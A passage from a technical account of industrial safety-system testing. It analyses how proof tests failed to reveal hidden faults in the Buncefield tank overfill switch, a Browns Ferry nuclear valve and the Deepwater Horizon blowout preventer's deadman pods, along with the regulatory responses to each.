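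TAV thought double-throw contacts inadvisable for alarms because an installer could connect them wrongly. It meant them for jobs such as starting pumps. Its published documents did not explain the difference, which emerged only during the investigation. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) extended an earlier warning to some single-throw switches with a different magnet arrangement.

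The Authority blames all three companies. TAV should have reviewed the redesign rigorously and explained the padlock, Motherwell's experienced staff should have known better than to rely on TAV, and HOSL should have understood its own safety equipment. The redesign still looks like the most important error, because a notch or a pin would have kept the lever up whatever the installers believed about the padlock.

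### Why the switch passed its tests

HOSL's test procedure called for a test of the switches and their alarms every month. It did not change when the new switches arrived. It referred to them by the name of another manufacturer, did not describe the new test method, and did not tell the tester to finish with the lever level and the padlock on. A test could therefore go as follows:

1. The technician raises the lever. The magnet rises, the contacts change over and the alarm sounds.
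2. The technician records a pass.
3. The technician lowers the lever too far, or lets go and it falls. The switch is now dead.
4. A month later the technician raises the lever from its lowest position. The alarm sounds again, and the switch gets another pass.

The switch passed every test because lifting the lever temporarily corrected the fault that the previous test had caused. A long record of passes would therefore not show whether the switch had been working in the weeks between tests. A technician who found the lever hanging down could recognise the fault only by knowing that the lever belonged in the level position.

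A reliability calculation would have given the switch an excellent PFDavg. With the 300 FIT of the level sensor in the worked example and a perfect monthly test, it would be about 0.0001. If the lever was down for one month in ten, the real figure would be 0.1, about 900 times higher. The Authority says that staff frequently left the switch inoperable but doesn't say how often, so the true figure may have been much worse. The last section put the floor set by errors made during tests at one in a hundred for a careful site, but here it may have been close to one.

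Even with the padlock on, the lever test could not have detected that the floating lid had sunk, because it moved the magnet directly. The monthly test also stopped at the alarm. Once a year the depot tested a live shutdown, from the switch to the valves, but started it from only one tank.

Nobody had calculated either interval. The monthly date was apparently convenient because staff already measured the tanks by hand at the end of each month. That measuring seems to have taken priority, and some switch tests were late. It is unclear from the records whether every tank in use had its test. There is also no evidence that the new switches were tested immediately after installation. The first recorded pass was for the test due at the end of July 2004, which staff completed in August.

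HOSL also had no SIL or probability of failure on demand as a reliability target for the trip. A handwritten risk assessment for overfilling Tank 912 contained arithmetic errors and treated the gauge system as a SIL 1 protective system. The gauge was part of the normal control of filling, and its failure was one of the main reasons the tank might need protection. Industry guidance on testing such systems had existed since 1980, but HOSL had apparently not applied it.

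The test should have ended with a check that the lever was level and locked. Changing the test interval would not have kept the switch working, because every test was another chance to leave the lever down.

### Signals that nobody followed up

The switch mattered so much that night because the gauge was known to be unreliable. It had stuck 14 times, about once a week, between 31 August 2005, when Tank 912 came back into use after maintenance, and the day of the explosion. Sometimes a supervisor freed it by "stowing", raising the sensing element to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. At other times Motherwell sent an engineer. On at least one visit the engineers adjusted stiff gears and noted that the main drum's bearings needed replacing, but nobody replaced them. The gauge was working whenever an engineer left, so each visit seemed to have solved the problem.

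None of the 14 failures appeared in the depot's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Motherwell did not ask why it kept being called out for the same fault.

A gauge that fails once a week also increases how often the switch is needed. If one in fifty of the roughly 50 failures a year (an illustrative fraction) came late in a delivery and escaped notice, the switch would be needed about once a year. If the switch failed on one demand in ten, the worst that SIL 1 allows, the tank would overflow about once in ten years, compared with about once a year if the switch were dead. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the two weaknesses made each other worse, because the unreliable gauge made supervisors depend more on the switch, and with the switch out of action, preventing an overflow depended entirely on the gauge.

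A simple automatic check could have revealed the stuck gauge. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if a reading stayed flat while a tank was filling. The depot's version could compare a tank's actual movement with the movement the operator had entered, but the supervisors did not use this function as intended, and on the night of the accident it was not set up properly for Tank 912.

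The depot had a history of running tanks without a working switch. In March 2003 staff missed the monthly test on Tanks 911 and 912 because the pull cords had failed. They repaired the cord on Tank 912, but in September they reported the switch on Tank 911 as unserviceable. Over the following months the test sheets alternated between apparent passes and failures, until HOSL decided in March 2004 to replace both switches. Tank 911, which was heavily used for unleaded petrol, ran for at least nine months without a working switch. Tank 912 stayed in use from early April 2004, when staff knew that its switch did not work, until the new one arrived on 1 July. Although testing had revealed the faults, the depot kept using the tanks, and there is no sign that anyone arranged a substitute for the switches, such as a person watching the level.

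The control room screen also had a red emergency stop button. It was meant to close all the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell never tested the button. Even a working button might have taken some minutes to close the valves. Without it, the staff had three ways to stop the pipeline that was filling Tank 912. They could telephone another terminal, go to a manual call point on the neighbouring site, or wait for the level switch to act.

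One control-room supervisor asked for a back-up level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. Supervisors also brought in a small alarm clock to keep track of deliveries and sometimes to remind them that a tank was nearly full. Macleod (2025), in *Buncefield*, calls the clock a cry for help and says that operating staff distrusted the switch even though it passed its maintenance tests. But the Authority says supervisors used the clock mainly to follow changes of fuel on a different pipeline, which the depot itself controlled. The clock was a poor safeguard for Tank 912 because the supervisors could not see the flow rate from the pipeline that was filling it.

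Overwork explains some of the neglect. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, and with overtime some worked 84 hours in seven days. The engineer drawing up a list of safety-critical equipment had spent two years on it and had asked for help but received none. But the depot had also had a clear warning. A judge in a later commercial case accepted that a near miss in August 2003 had been a dress rehearsal for the accident. Independent auditors also told the depot in 2004 to check the competence of its contractors, and it did little or nothing in response.

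### Convictions and fines

On 16 July 2010 a judge at St Albans Crown Court sentenced five companies. Total UK and the British Pipeline Agency had pleaded guilty. A jury had convicted HOSL, TAV and Motherwell on the safety charges.

| Company | Part in the accident | Total fine | Fine for safety offences | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the depot day to day for HOSL | £3,600,000 | £3,000,000 | £2,600,000 |
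| HOSL | Operator of the depot in law | £1,450,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the pipeline and a neighbouring site | £300,000 | £150,000 | £480,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Made the switch | £1,000 | £1,000 | £500 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Fitted the switch and maintained the gauge | £1,000 | £1,000 | £500 |

The companies together paid about £9.4 million. The heavy penalties went to those that ran the depot without understanding it, and the two firms whose mistakes had disabled the switch paid £3,000 between them. The judge attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency than to cost cutting. *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield blast* (BBC News) gives the overall sums for Total and HOSL, and *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* (Process Engineering) gives the split of Total's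 fine.

### The pin, the safety alert and the new standards

After the accident TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below level, so forgetting the padlock no longer disables the switch. The redesign removes this latent failure without relying on technicians to read the instructions.

Switches without the pin were already in service elsewhere in Britain and abroad. HSE issued its first alert on 4 July 2006, nearly seven months after the explosion, and passed it to industry bodies in Europe, the United States and Canada. It told operators to find out at once whether they had such switches, check that the locking device was in place, and make sure they held the manufacturer's instructions and records of correct installation and testing. Until the manufacturer's part arrived, they could secure the 1996 lever with a 5 mm pin held by a padlock or chain. Operators who could not confirm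 that a switch worked could instead use close supervision and measure the tank by hand. HSE also served legal notices on Cynergy3 Components, the successor to TAV's switch business, requiring it to contact known users and rewrite its instructions.

The alert covered the older switches with a notch as well as the newer ones. It also said that a switch could appear to function normally when tested and still be inoperative in service.

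The broader standards came from the Process Safety Leadership Group, in which the regulators worked with industry and trade unions. Its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) applies in full to petrol tanks with walls over 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Each of these tanks should have an overfill trip of at least SIL 1 that complies with IEC 61511. The trip should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The receiving depot should also be able to stop the flow itself. A site that follows the guidance will normally satisfy the law, though it may use other measures that reduce the risk as much. Existing sites had six months to compare themselves with the guidance and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulators.

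Several of its rules on proof testing answer faults in the Buncefield regime:

- Sites should test the whole trip where they can, from the sensor in contact with the liquid to the valve. If they must test it in parts, the parts should overlap.
- They should use real liquid to operate the sensor where practicable. A simulated test is acceptable only if the site can show that nothing would stop the liquid from operating the sensor at a genuine high level.
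- They should test before and after any maintenance or repair.
- They should calculate the test interval from failure rates and the required reliability, then revise it in the light of their own records.

The second rule would have prohibited the lever test on Tank 912, because a fallen lever could do what the rule forbids. A test with real liquid would also have failed if the lever was down at the start. The group prefers sensors that give a continuous reading to simple switches, and suggests an alarm for when the trip's sensor disagrees with the gauge. Such an alarm could have alerted the control room to the stuck gauge soon after 03:05.

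The guidance is weaker on the arithmetic. The Process Safety Leadership Group calculates a PFDavg of 0.0038 for an example trip with one sensor and one valve, and 0.0011 for one with two of each. Both are within SIL 2, but the calculations assume that the yearly test finds every dangerous failure, and they leave out the chance that a technician leaves the trip disabled. The group refers readers to IEC 61511 for protection against systematic failures. Elsewhere it asks sites to consider human error when they write test procedures, and to review every change of equipment. A site that followed all of this would probably have caught the Buncefield fault, which a site relying on the calculation alone would have missed.

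The 2009 standards are still in use. HSE lists them in its *Buncefield response*, although the standards document is now in the National Archives, and HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025) credits them with setting new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown. The Environment Agency says in *Buncefield* (2025) that it has worked with the operators at Buncefield to make sure they put the standards in place. The British Pipeline Agency, which took 14 years to return to operation there, still organises its safety work under the group's headings, including proof testing, as slides from its *Buncefield 20 Years on* (2025) show.

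The Environment Agency also says that safety has improved, and notes that in 13 years no accident at a major-hazard site has done serious environmental harm beyond the site. This is weak evidence about overfill trips, because they rarely face a demand. Proof test records would be better evidence, if the technicians also recorded the state in which they found and left each trip.

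## Browns Ferry, 2010: a valve that passed its tests with its disc detached

At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a valve's disc, the part that blocks the water, had broken off. The valve kept passing its tests because technicians checked only the parts that still moved. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, owns the plant and its three reactors. TVA's last full account of the failure is *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012).

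### The valve and its parts

A reactor core keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and can melt if no water reaches it. At Browns Ferry Unit 1, the residual heat removal system supplies that water through two loops. The system removes this heat during a planned shutdown, and in an accident it injects water once the reactor's pressure is low. All the water that Loop II sends to the reactor passes through one 24-inch valve, which is normally open. Operators partly close it to control the flow during a shutdown. They close it fully to cool the containment, the structure around the reactor, instead of the reactor itself.

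The valve has four main parts:

- The motor drives the stem about 19 inches up or down.
- The stem is a rod with a wide shoulder at its lower end.
- The skirt surrounds the shoulder and screws into the back of the disc. Small welds stop it from unscrewing.
- The disc, which weighs about 850 pounds, sits on a ring-shaped seat and blocks the flow when the valve is closed.

When the valve opens, the shoulder pulls on the skirt, and the skirt lifts the disc. When the valve closes, the stem presses directly on the disc. If the disc separates from the skirt, the motor can still push the disc shut but can no longer lift it. The stem still travels its full distance in both directions.

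On 23 October 2010, with the reactor shut down for refuelling, operators started a pump to cool the core through Loop II. The control room lights showed the valve open, but no water flowed. They stopped the pump after 110 seconds and had Loop I running within about 15 minutes.

Workers later found the disc detached and wedged in its seat, and needed hydraulic jacks and heat to free it. By then the motor had driven the stem at least four more times, forcing the disc further in, so the effort needed is weak evidence of how firmly it was stuck before those attempts. Operators had last confirmed flow through the valve on 13 March 2009, so the loop may have been blocked for 19 months. The plant's operating rules allowed one loop to be out of action for seven days.

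### What the technicians observed

Three routine checks involved the valve:

| Check | Frequency | What technicians observed | Could it reveal a detached disc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke test | Every quarter | Indicator lights and travel time | No |
| Position check | Every two years | Movement of the stem | No |
| Flow test of a one-way valve on the same pipe | Once per operating cycle | At least 9,000 gallons a minute | Only if the disc blocked the flow |

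The first two checks used the stem to indicate what the disc was doing, which works only while the two are joined, and the joint failed. From October 2006 to August 2010, the quarterly travel time stayed between 33.1 and 33.9 seconds, which showed that the motor and stem were working. Proof test coverage for a detached disc was zero, so more frequent testing would not have helped.

The figures come from TVA's written answers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Guthrie (2011), an NRC branch chief, put them on the public record in *Submittal of Reference Documents Related to EA-11-018 for Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*. TVA pointed out that the flow test also covered the failed valve, since water had to pass through it. The next flow test was due in the October 2010 outage, and the operators discovered the blockage before they could begin it. The plant therefore tested the valve's real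 function, but only about every 18 to 24 months.

Even a flow test can miss a detached disc. TVA believes that the disc had come off by November 2008, and that in March 2009 the flowing water lifted it out of the way and passed through the valve normally. Operators then closed the valve and, on TVA's account, the stem pushed the loose disc back into its seat, where it later blocked the flow.

### Signs that the disc had come off

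On 31 October 2008, technicians recorded the current that the valve's motor drew as the valve moved. Pulling a disc off its seat takes extra effort, which usually appears as a spike in the current. The Loop II valve produced no spike, although the matching valve in Loop I did. According to NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011), the procedure gave no criterion for judging the trace, and a fuller review would probably have revealed the separation sooner.

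The missing spike was a reason to investigate, but it did not prove that the disc had detached. The valve had shown no spike after its 2006 overhaul either, which TVA attributed to low friction on newly machined surfaces. A similar valve on Unit 3 showed the spike in some years and not in others, and inspectors later found its disc firmly attached. A flow test could have shown whether the disc was still attached.

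Another clue came that autumn, when workers tried to vent the valve and got about two cups of water instead of a steady stream. They assumed the vent line was plugged. NRC staff later asked whether the stuck disc had been holding back the water. TVA replied that a plugged line was the obvious cause and that nobody had reason to suspect the disc.

A stricter test programme might also have caught the fault. In Generic Letter 89-10, issued in 1989, the NRC told plants to show that their motor-operated valves would work under accident conditions, and to keep testing them. TVA at first included the injection valves. In 1994 it hired an engineering firm to identify valves that did not have to move in an accident. TVA then classed the injection valves as passive because they were already open, and told the NRC in 1997 and 2004 that it was leaving them out. Yet the plant's routine test programme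 listed the same valves as active.

The NRC found that TVA had wrongly classified the valves as passive, because TVA's own emergency instructions required operators to close them to cool the containment. TVA accepts that it misapplied the criteria and that the stricter programme might have revealed the fault earlier.

Even a valve in the programme could have an undetected fault. TVA's *Licensee Event Report 50-296/2024-001-00* (2024) describes one in a steam drain valve on Unit 3. From March 2014 to February 2024, the valve's motor controls might have stopped it before it sealed fully against accident pressure. TVA had found the same type of problem at another plant in 2020, but missed this valve when it reviewed Browns Ferry. A second valve on the same pipe could still have closed off the flow.

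### How a test pulled the disc off

TVA concluded that testing a neighbouring valve had caused the damage. A second valve sits between the failed one and the reactor, and technicians tested it periodically. In TVA's reconstruction:

1. During the test, water at reactor pressure entered the space between the two valves and stayed trapped there.
2. The pressure held the disc of the outer valve down on its seat.
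3. The motor tried to open the outer valve, and the stem pulled upwards on the skirt.
4. The thread gave way, and the skirt came out of the disc.

The thread on the skirt averaged 6.33 inches across, less than a millimetre under the 6.36 inches in the design. A thread of the right size would have held. TVA blamed the original manufacturer, Walworth, which had supplied the valve in the late 1960s. A spare skirt in TVA's stores was also undersized.

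The formulas for the best test interval treat a test as a cause of downtime and human error. At Browns Ferry, a test also put a damaging load on equipment that was not being tested. TVA afterwards told operators to move these valves only when the reactor was cold or the pressure difference was below 350 pounds per square inch. It also welded reinforcing plates across the joint on all six valves of the type, so the valves no longer depend on the thread.

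### The dispute over blame and risk

TVA and the NRC met in April 2011 to argue over how serious the failure was. TVA said it could not reasonably have found a manufacturing defect hidden inside the valve, and so had not performed badly. In its *Final Significance Determination of a Red Finding* (2011), the NRC replied that adequate tests would have revealed the failure sooner, whatever its cause. TVA also knew that the design was vulnerable. In 1974 a disc had come off the equivalent valve on Unit 2 and wedged in its seat, after vibration broke the small welds and let the disc unscrew.

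The NRC's main charge was that TVA had broken the test code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The code requires local observation of each valve every two years to confirm that its indicator is accurate. Where practicable, other evidence such as flow "should" supplement this observation. TVA cited an official ASME interpretation from 1998, which said the extra evidence was not required. The NRC's own guidance had also softened from "must" to "should".

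TVA's other defence was that the disc would have come free in an emergency. Pulses of pressure from the pump would have shaken it loose within seven minutes, soon enough to protect the core. TVA supported this with tests on a model, which it shook with air hammers. The NRC was unconvinced for several reasons:

- TVA had taken its longest release time from a single test.
- The hammers struck metal directly, whereas the pump's pulses would travel through water.
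- Some parts of the model were built to different scales.
- Discs had wedged at Browns Ferry in 1974 and 2010, and neither had come free while the system was running.

TVA could cite one precedent, from the San Onofre plant in California in the late 1980s. Flow there had stopped for a few minutes and then resumed, and workers later found a detached disc. The events of October 2010 do not show whether flow would have resumed at Browns Ferry, because the operators stopped the pump after less than two minutes. TVA's fire instructions warned operators not to run the pump without flow for more than seven and a half minutes, only 30 seconds longer than the disc might have taken to let water through.

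In most accidents, Loop I or another system could have cooled the core, but for fires that threatened Loop I, the plant's written instructions relied on Loop II. The NRC calculated that the broken valve had increased the chance of core damage by more than 1 in 10,000 per year. It rated the finding red, the most serious of its four colours, while TVA argued for green, the least serious.

TVA objected that the NRC had ignored other ways to get water to the core, and that standard methods overstated fire risk by a factor of five to ten or perhaps more. The NRC then gave credit for operators improvising without written procedures. This cut its estimate by a factor of about eight, but the result was still red. If TVA was right about the methods, the true figure could have been below the red threshold, but probably still well above 1 in a million a year, the upper limit for green.

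TVA appealed in June. The NRC found that the appeal did not meet its criteria but ordered an independent review anyway. In August 2011, the NRC kept the red rating but conceded that its own staff and industry experts read the test code differently. It left the code to be clarified separately and based the finding on broader failings, including the lack of a criterion for judging the current trace and the incorrect labeling of the valve as passive.

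TVA's reading of the code was defensible, but the company had overlooked evidence in its own records. In May, when TVA cited the trace to show that the disc had come off before the successful flow of March 2009, the NRC called it ambiguous. But in August the NRC used the same trace as evidence that the disc was detached. TVA also changed its position, and by 2012 it listed the passive label as a root cause, along with its failure to measure the old thread when it fitted a new disc in 1983.

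### US rules on verifying valve position

The first general response was an NRC notice in July 2012 warning about motor-operated valves disabled by separation of stem and disc (*Information Notices*, 2012). Indicator lights can also be wrong when the valve is intact. After a report from the Limerick plant in September 2012, the NRC warned that a flaw in control circuits could leave valves in the wrong position during an accident and cause that position to be indicated incorrectly.

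In July 2017, nearly seven years after the failure at Browns Ferry, the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Codes* (2017) required plants to supplement the lights with flow meters or other suitable instruments, to give assurance that the part blocking the flow is where it should be. ASME had called this optional in 1998. The requirement applies once a plant adopts the 2012 edition of the test code.

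In October 2022 the NRC accepted an alternative check for valves that are not susceptible to stem-disc separation. This spares plants some work on valves whose stem position reliably indicates disc position. But those valves have to be identified correctly, and such judgments can be wrong, as when TVA classified the Browns Ferry valve as passive.

The valve test rules may loosen further. The NRC proposed licensing reforms on 1 July 2026, according to Power Magazine. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that plants could request alternatives to more of the requirements in the regulation that contains those rules. The effect on valve testing would depend on which requests the NRC approved.

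### LaSalle, 2017

On 11 February 2017, workers at Exelon's LaSalle plant in Illinois tried to refill an emergency cooling pipe on Unit 2 but could not get water past the injection valve. *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the valve's discs had separated from the stem in the closed position. The valve normally stays closed and must open in an emergency.

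An Anchor Darling double disc gate valve differs in design from the valve at Browns Ferry Unit 1. Its stem screws into a wedge that carries two discs, and a pin passes through the joint. The maker is supposed to tighten the joint so firmly that the pin carries no load. If the joint is loose, the motor's torque acts on the pin and can eventually shear it.

Pins of this kind had failed at Browns Ferry in 2001, 2008 and 2012. According to *Recommendations to Resolve Flowserve 10CFR Part 21 Notification* (Neckowicz, Trappett and Smith, 2017), a report for the owners of boiling water reactors, the valve maker Flowserve warned plants about the pins in 2013 and said that no external test could show whether a joint had been tight enough when it left the factory. The owners' group recommended indirect checks, including motor diagnostics and watching for excessive stem rotation.

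Exelon carried out the checks. A diagnostic test in 2015 recorded anomalies that were absent in 2005 and 2011, but engineers connected them with the joint only after the valve failed. Workers also checked the stem's rotation, following the guidance, on 8 February 2017, three days before they found the discs detached. The discs separated during that outage, so they may still have been attached at the time of the check.

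Plants learned much more by dismantling valves of this kind. They found loose joints in 24 of the 26 they opened, and workers could unscrew the wedge by hand once the pin was out. In December 2016 the owners' group gave plants up to six years to make repairs, largely because no disc had yet separated in service, but the LaSalle valve failed two months later.

NRC inspectors concluded that the sister valve on LaSalle Unit 1 was certain to fail eventually if it had not already. Exelon had wanted to wait for the next refuelling, but shut the reactor down that June to replace the valve's internal parts. The NRC identified a violation in how Exelon had set the motor's torque, but declined to issue it because the defect was too subtle to foresee. Lochbaum likewise blames the industry guidance more than Exelon. The NRC was more lenient with Exelon than with TVA, which received a red finding for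 Browns Ferry, even though both owners had overlooked evidence in a trace. But Exelon had followed advice written for this fault, whereas TVA had removed its valve from the programme most likely to find such a fault.

### Browns Ferry Unit 3, 2024

The attempt to fix loose joints seems to have contributed to another failure. On 3 March 2024, workers troubleshooting a steam valve in the high-pressure emergency cooling system of Browns Ferry Unit 3 saw its stem rotate too far. The stem had broken about two threads into the wedge, and the valve could neither open nor close as required. TVA's *10 CFR 21 Notification* (2025) gives the valve's serial number, which comes directly after that of the valve whose pin failed in 2001.

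Flowserve could not determine whether there was a defect, so TVA commissioned two independent analyses, which NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 04, 2025* (2025) summarises. One found that years of heat had made the steel brittle and that pulling and bending forces had then snapped it. The other traced the bending to a badly fitting joint and also named excessive torque as a factor.

After Flowserve's warning in 2013, plants tightened these joints to a higher torque. TVA's *Final Evaluation of 10 CFR 21 Notification* (2026) identifies 18 valves at Browns Ferry with the higher torque, the same steel and temperatures of at least 500 degrees Fahrenheit. TVA plans to evaluate them and replace any susceptible stems. The document also includes advice to use less torque and to consider measuring the stretch or clamping force in the joint directly. Friction in the thread varies so much that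 stem torque is a poor guide to how tightly the joint is clamped.

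## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: hidden faults in both emergency control pods

Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned and run by Transocean, relied on two identical control pods for an automatic emergency function that should have sealed its well. Both pods had hidden faults, and there is no sign that anyone had tested the function. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The main account of the equipment is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

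### The blowout preventer and its deadman function

A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of a well, in this case on the seabed. The drill pipe runs down through the middle. Cameron built the preventer at Macondo, which had served the rig since 2001. It could close the well in three main ways:

- An annular preventer squeezes a ring of rubber around the pipe.
- A pipe ram closes around the pipe from both sides.
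- A blind shear ram cuts through the pipe with two blades and then seals the whole bore.

The blind shear ram had two closing circuits. The crew could use one to close the ram at about 1,500 pounds per square inch when no pipe was in the way. The other had its own electrical valves and closed the ram at 4,000 pounds per square inch to cut pipe. The emergency functions used this high-pressure circuit.

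One of those functions was the deadman, meant for a fire or explosion that cut the rig off from the preventer. Once the crew had armed it, it would automatically close the blind shear ram if three things failed together: power and signals from the rig, communication between the two pods, and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

The blue and yellow pods each held two computers, A and B. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery for emergencies, and the two shared a 27-volt battery that powered the pod's valves. In each pod, a solenoid valve controlled the high-pressure circuit. The valve had two coils, one for each computer, and current through either coil alone could create a magnetic field that lifted a plunger and let hydraulic fluid through to the ram. Any one of the four computers should therefore have been able to close the ram.

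### The night of the blowout

The crew was preparing to leave the well so that a production facility could take over later. BP and Transocean staff had misread a pressure test and believed the cement at the bottom was holding. Oil and gas began to enter the well at about 20:51. At about 21:43 the crew closed an annular preventer, which leaked. About four minutes later they closed a pipe ram, which sealed the space around the pipe, but the gas already above it kept rising to the rig.

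The first explosions came at about 21:49. A few minutes later someone pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well. It didn't work because the explosions had already cut communication with the blowout preventer. The same damage should have triggered the deadman, an automatic closing function, but the well kept flowing. On 22 April a remotely operated vehicle triggered another automatic closing function, which also failed to stop the oil.

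### The fault in each pod

Investigators found several wires in the blue pod missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. According to the Board's reconstruction, the pod wrongly detected a loss of power and signals from the rig. It then began monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, as it would in a real emergency. This drained the 27-volt battery before 20 April, and without it neither of the pod's computers could open a valve.

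The evidence points to the wiring as the cause of the flat 27-volt battery, though age could also explain it. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a study by the Board's consultants, concludes that technicians had probably last replaced the blue pod's batteries in November 2007. Cameron advised replacing them after a year in operation. But the 9-volt batteries still worked after the accident even though they ran around the clock, while the 27-volt battery was seldom used.

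The yellow pod's fault was in the solenoid valve for the high-pressure circuit. Somebody had swapped two of the valve's four wires, so when both of the pod's computers sent current, the magnetic fields of the two coils cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. The valve opened normally when only one coil had current, so the pod could close the ram only if one of its computers failed.

### How a weak battery may have rescued the yellow pod

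One of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries probably failed. After salvagers had raised the preventer, investigators triggered the deadman system through that pod three times. The ram closed each time, but with a delay in the first test. Later tests showed that computer B's battery had failed. The Chemical Safety Board infers that the coils opposed each other during the first test until this battery died, and that the other coil then opened the valve. The Board reproduced the effect with a similar valve, which stayed shut when the wires were swapped and both coils were powered, and opened once one supply stopped.

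Batteries deliver less power in the cold, and the water at the wellhead was about 2°C, compared with about 21°C in the tests. The Board concludes that computer B was probably already out of action on 20 April, and that this hidden fault cancelled the effect of the other one, so the remaining coil worked alone and the ram moved.

Much of this argument depends on temperature. When engineers tested the deadman in early May 2010, after bringing the yellow pod to the surface, the valve did not open. Battery B presumably had enough power then, so it must have been too weak on the seabed and recovered in the warmth. This is plausible for a battery near the end of its life. However, heat from the electronics may have kept the computers at about 16°C on the seabed, which would reduce the temperature difference between the seabed and the surface. The Board's calculations indicate that 16°C was still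 cold enough to affect the battery.

The ram then failed to cut the pipe because the pipe had buckled and part of it lay outside the reach of the blades. The ram squeezed and punctured the pipe without closing fully.

The Board traces the buckling to the pipe ram that the crew had closed at 21:47. Closing it left high pressure inside the drill pipe and much lower pressure outside it, above the ram. No pipe is perfectly straight, and where it curves slightly, the wall on the outside of the curve has a larger area for the pressure to push on. If the pressure inside rises far enough, the extra force bends the pipe further until it buckles.

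On this account, the crew's closure of the pipe ram caused the blind shear ram to fail, so that it pierced the pipe and restarted the flow. The deadman partly worked, which may have made matters worse, although the pipe might not have held for long on a burning rig anyway.

### Other accounts of the deadman

The deadman may instead have done nothing on 20 April, leaving the ram open until the remotely operated vehicle intervened on 22 April. Video supports the view that the closing function worked that day but does not show whether the ram had already moved.

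Transocean argued that the deadman had worked on 20 April through the blue pod and that the pod's 27-volt battery ran down afterwards, which would reflect better on the company's maintenance. The Board rejects this because the faulty wiring would have drained the battery beforehand.

BP, the offshore regulator, the National Academy of Engineering and a presidential commission also considered whether the deadman had worked, but they published before the last round of tests. Those tests revealed that the settings for powering one coil and both coils were reversed on the investigators' test equipment. The miswired valve had therefore opened with only one coil powered, not with both as published reports had said.

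The Board considers its account the most likely but does not rule out every alternative. It also thinks the two coils may have fired at slightly different times, which could have opened the valve in brief bursts.

### Emergency functions that nobody tested

Before the accident, US rules did not require a rig like the Deepwater Horizon to have a deadman, and neither the rules nor the industry's recommended practice required anyone to test one. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that deadman systems had almost no diagnostics, so the first sign of a dead sensor or battery would be a failure on demand. Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested the critical parts of the deadman before lowering the preventer to the well, or had tested the deadman itself on the seabed.

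The crew regularly tested the blind shear ram, but through the low-pressure circuit, so the tests never used the miswired valve. Recommended practice called for a weekly test of every operational "component", which the industry took to mean the ram and not each circuit that could close it. Repeated use of the high-pressure circuit could wear the ram, which was a reason to avoid it. The Board suggests testing that circuit from each pod at suitable intervals.

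Even a high-pressure test would not have shown whether the ram could cut pipe, because crews test it with no pipe in the bore, since cutting can damage the blades. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used 6⅝-inch pipe, which the ram could not reliably shear according to Cameron's published limits. The crew had devised a two-step workaround, but the automatic functions could not carry it out. The pipe in the preventer on 20 April was a different size.

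The crew also had no way to check the batteries on the seabed, a problem for any standby device that relies on a battery, including a defibrillator. A simple voltage reading might not have helped, because batteries of this type keep a normal voltage until they have to deliver current, and can recover some voltage afterwards. Investigators missed the failed battery twice, first because they measured it with no load and then because they used an unrealistic load.

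Cameron's acceptance procedures would have caught both wiring faults. For a solenoid valve, the tester powers each coil separately and then both together, and the miswired valve would have failed the last step. Transocean's 2002 instructions for rebuilding these valves also included a test with both coils powered. Internal emails suggest that staff rebuilt the faulty valve on the rig, but Transocean could find no record of a test.

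For the pods, Cameron's procedure runs the deadman through each of the four computers separately:

1. The tester cuts power and signals, and confirms that nothing happens for 30 seconds.
2. The tester cuts hydraulic pressure, and confirms that the deadman acts within 15 seconds.
3. The tester restores everything and repeats the test with the two cuts in the opposite order.

The blue pod's wiring would have made the deadman act too early, after only one of the two cuts.

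### Why a joint test can hide a dead pod

One way to test a deadman is to cut power and hydraulic pressure, as in an emergency, and see whether the ram closes. This tests all four computers at once, so the ram would still close even if three of them had failed. The rig's control system gave the crew no way to test them individually.

A rough calculation shows what this costs. Suppose that each pod has a 5% chance of a latent failure in a year, that failures are independent, and that the crew tests once a year for ten years. If the crew tests each pod separately and repairs any fault, the chance that both are dead at time t after a test is about (λDU · t)². Averaged over the test interval, this gives

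PFDavg ≈ (λDU · T)² / 3 = 0.05² / 3 ≈ 0.0008

If the crew tests the pods only together, a failed pod goes unnoticed until the other fails too. The average probability of failure on demand over the ten years is then about 0.0076, roughly nine times higher, and the system drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. By the end of the ten years, there is about an even chance that one pod has failed without anyone knowing. These figures cover only random failures, but a joint test can also hide wiring errors like those at Macondo from the first day.

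Testing each computer separately would not have been enough either. The table shows which tests could reveal each fault if it were the only one in the system:

| Fault | All four computers together | One pod at a time | One computer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue pod's 27-volt battery flat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow pod's coils opposed | No | Yes | No |
| Yellow pod's 9-volt battery flat | No | No | Yes |

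The opposed coils pass when the computers are tested one at a time, because each coil works alone. They fail only when both computers in the pod are running, so they also pass a test of the two together if computer B's battery is flat. A reliable programme would therefore test each computer alone and then each pod with both of its computers running.

### US rules since the accident

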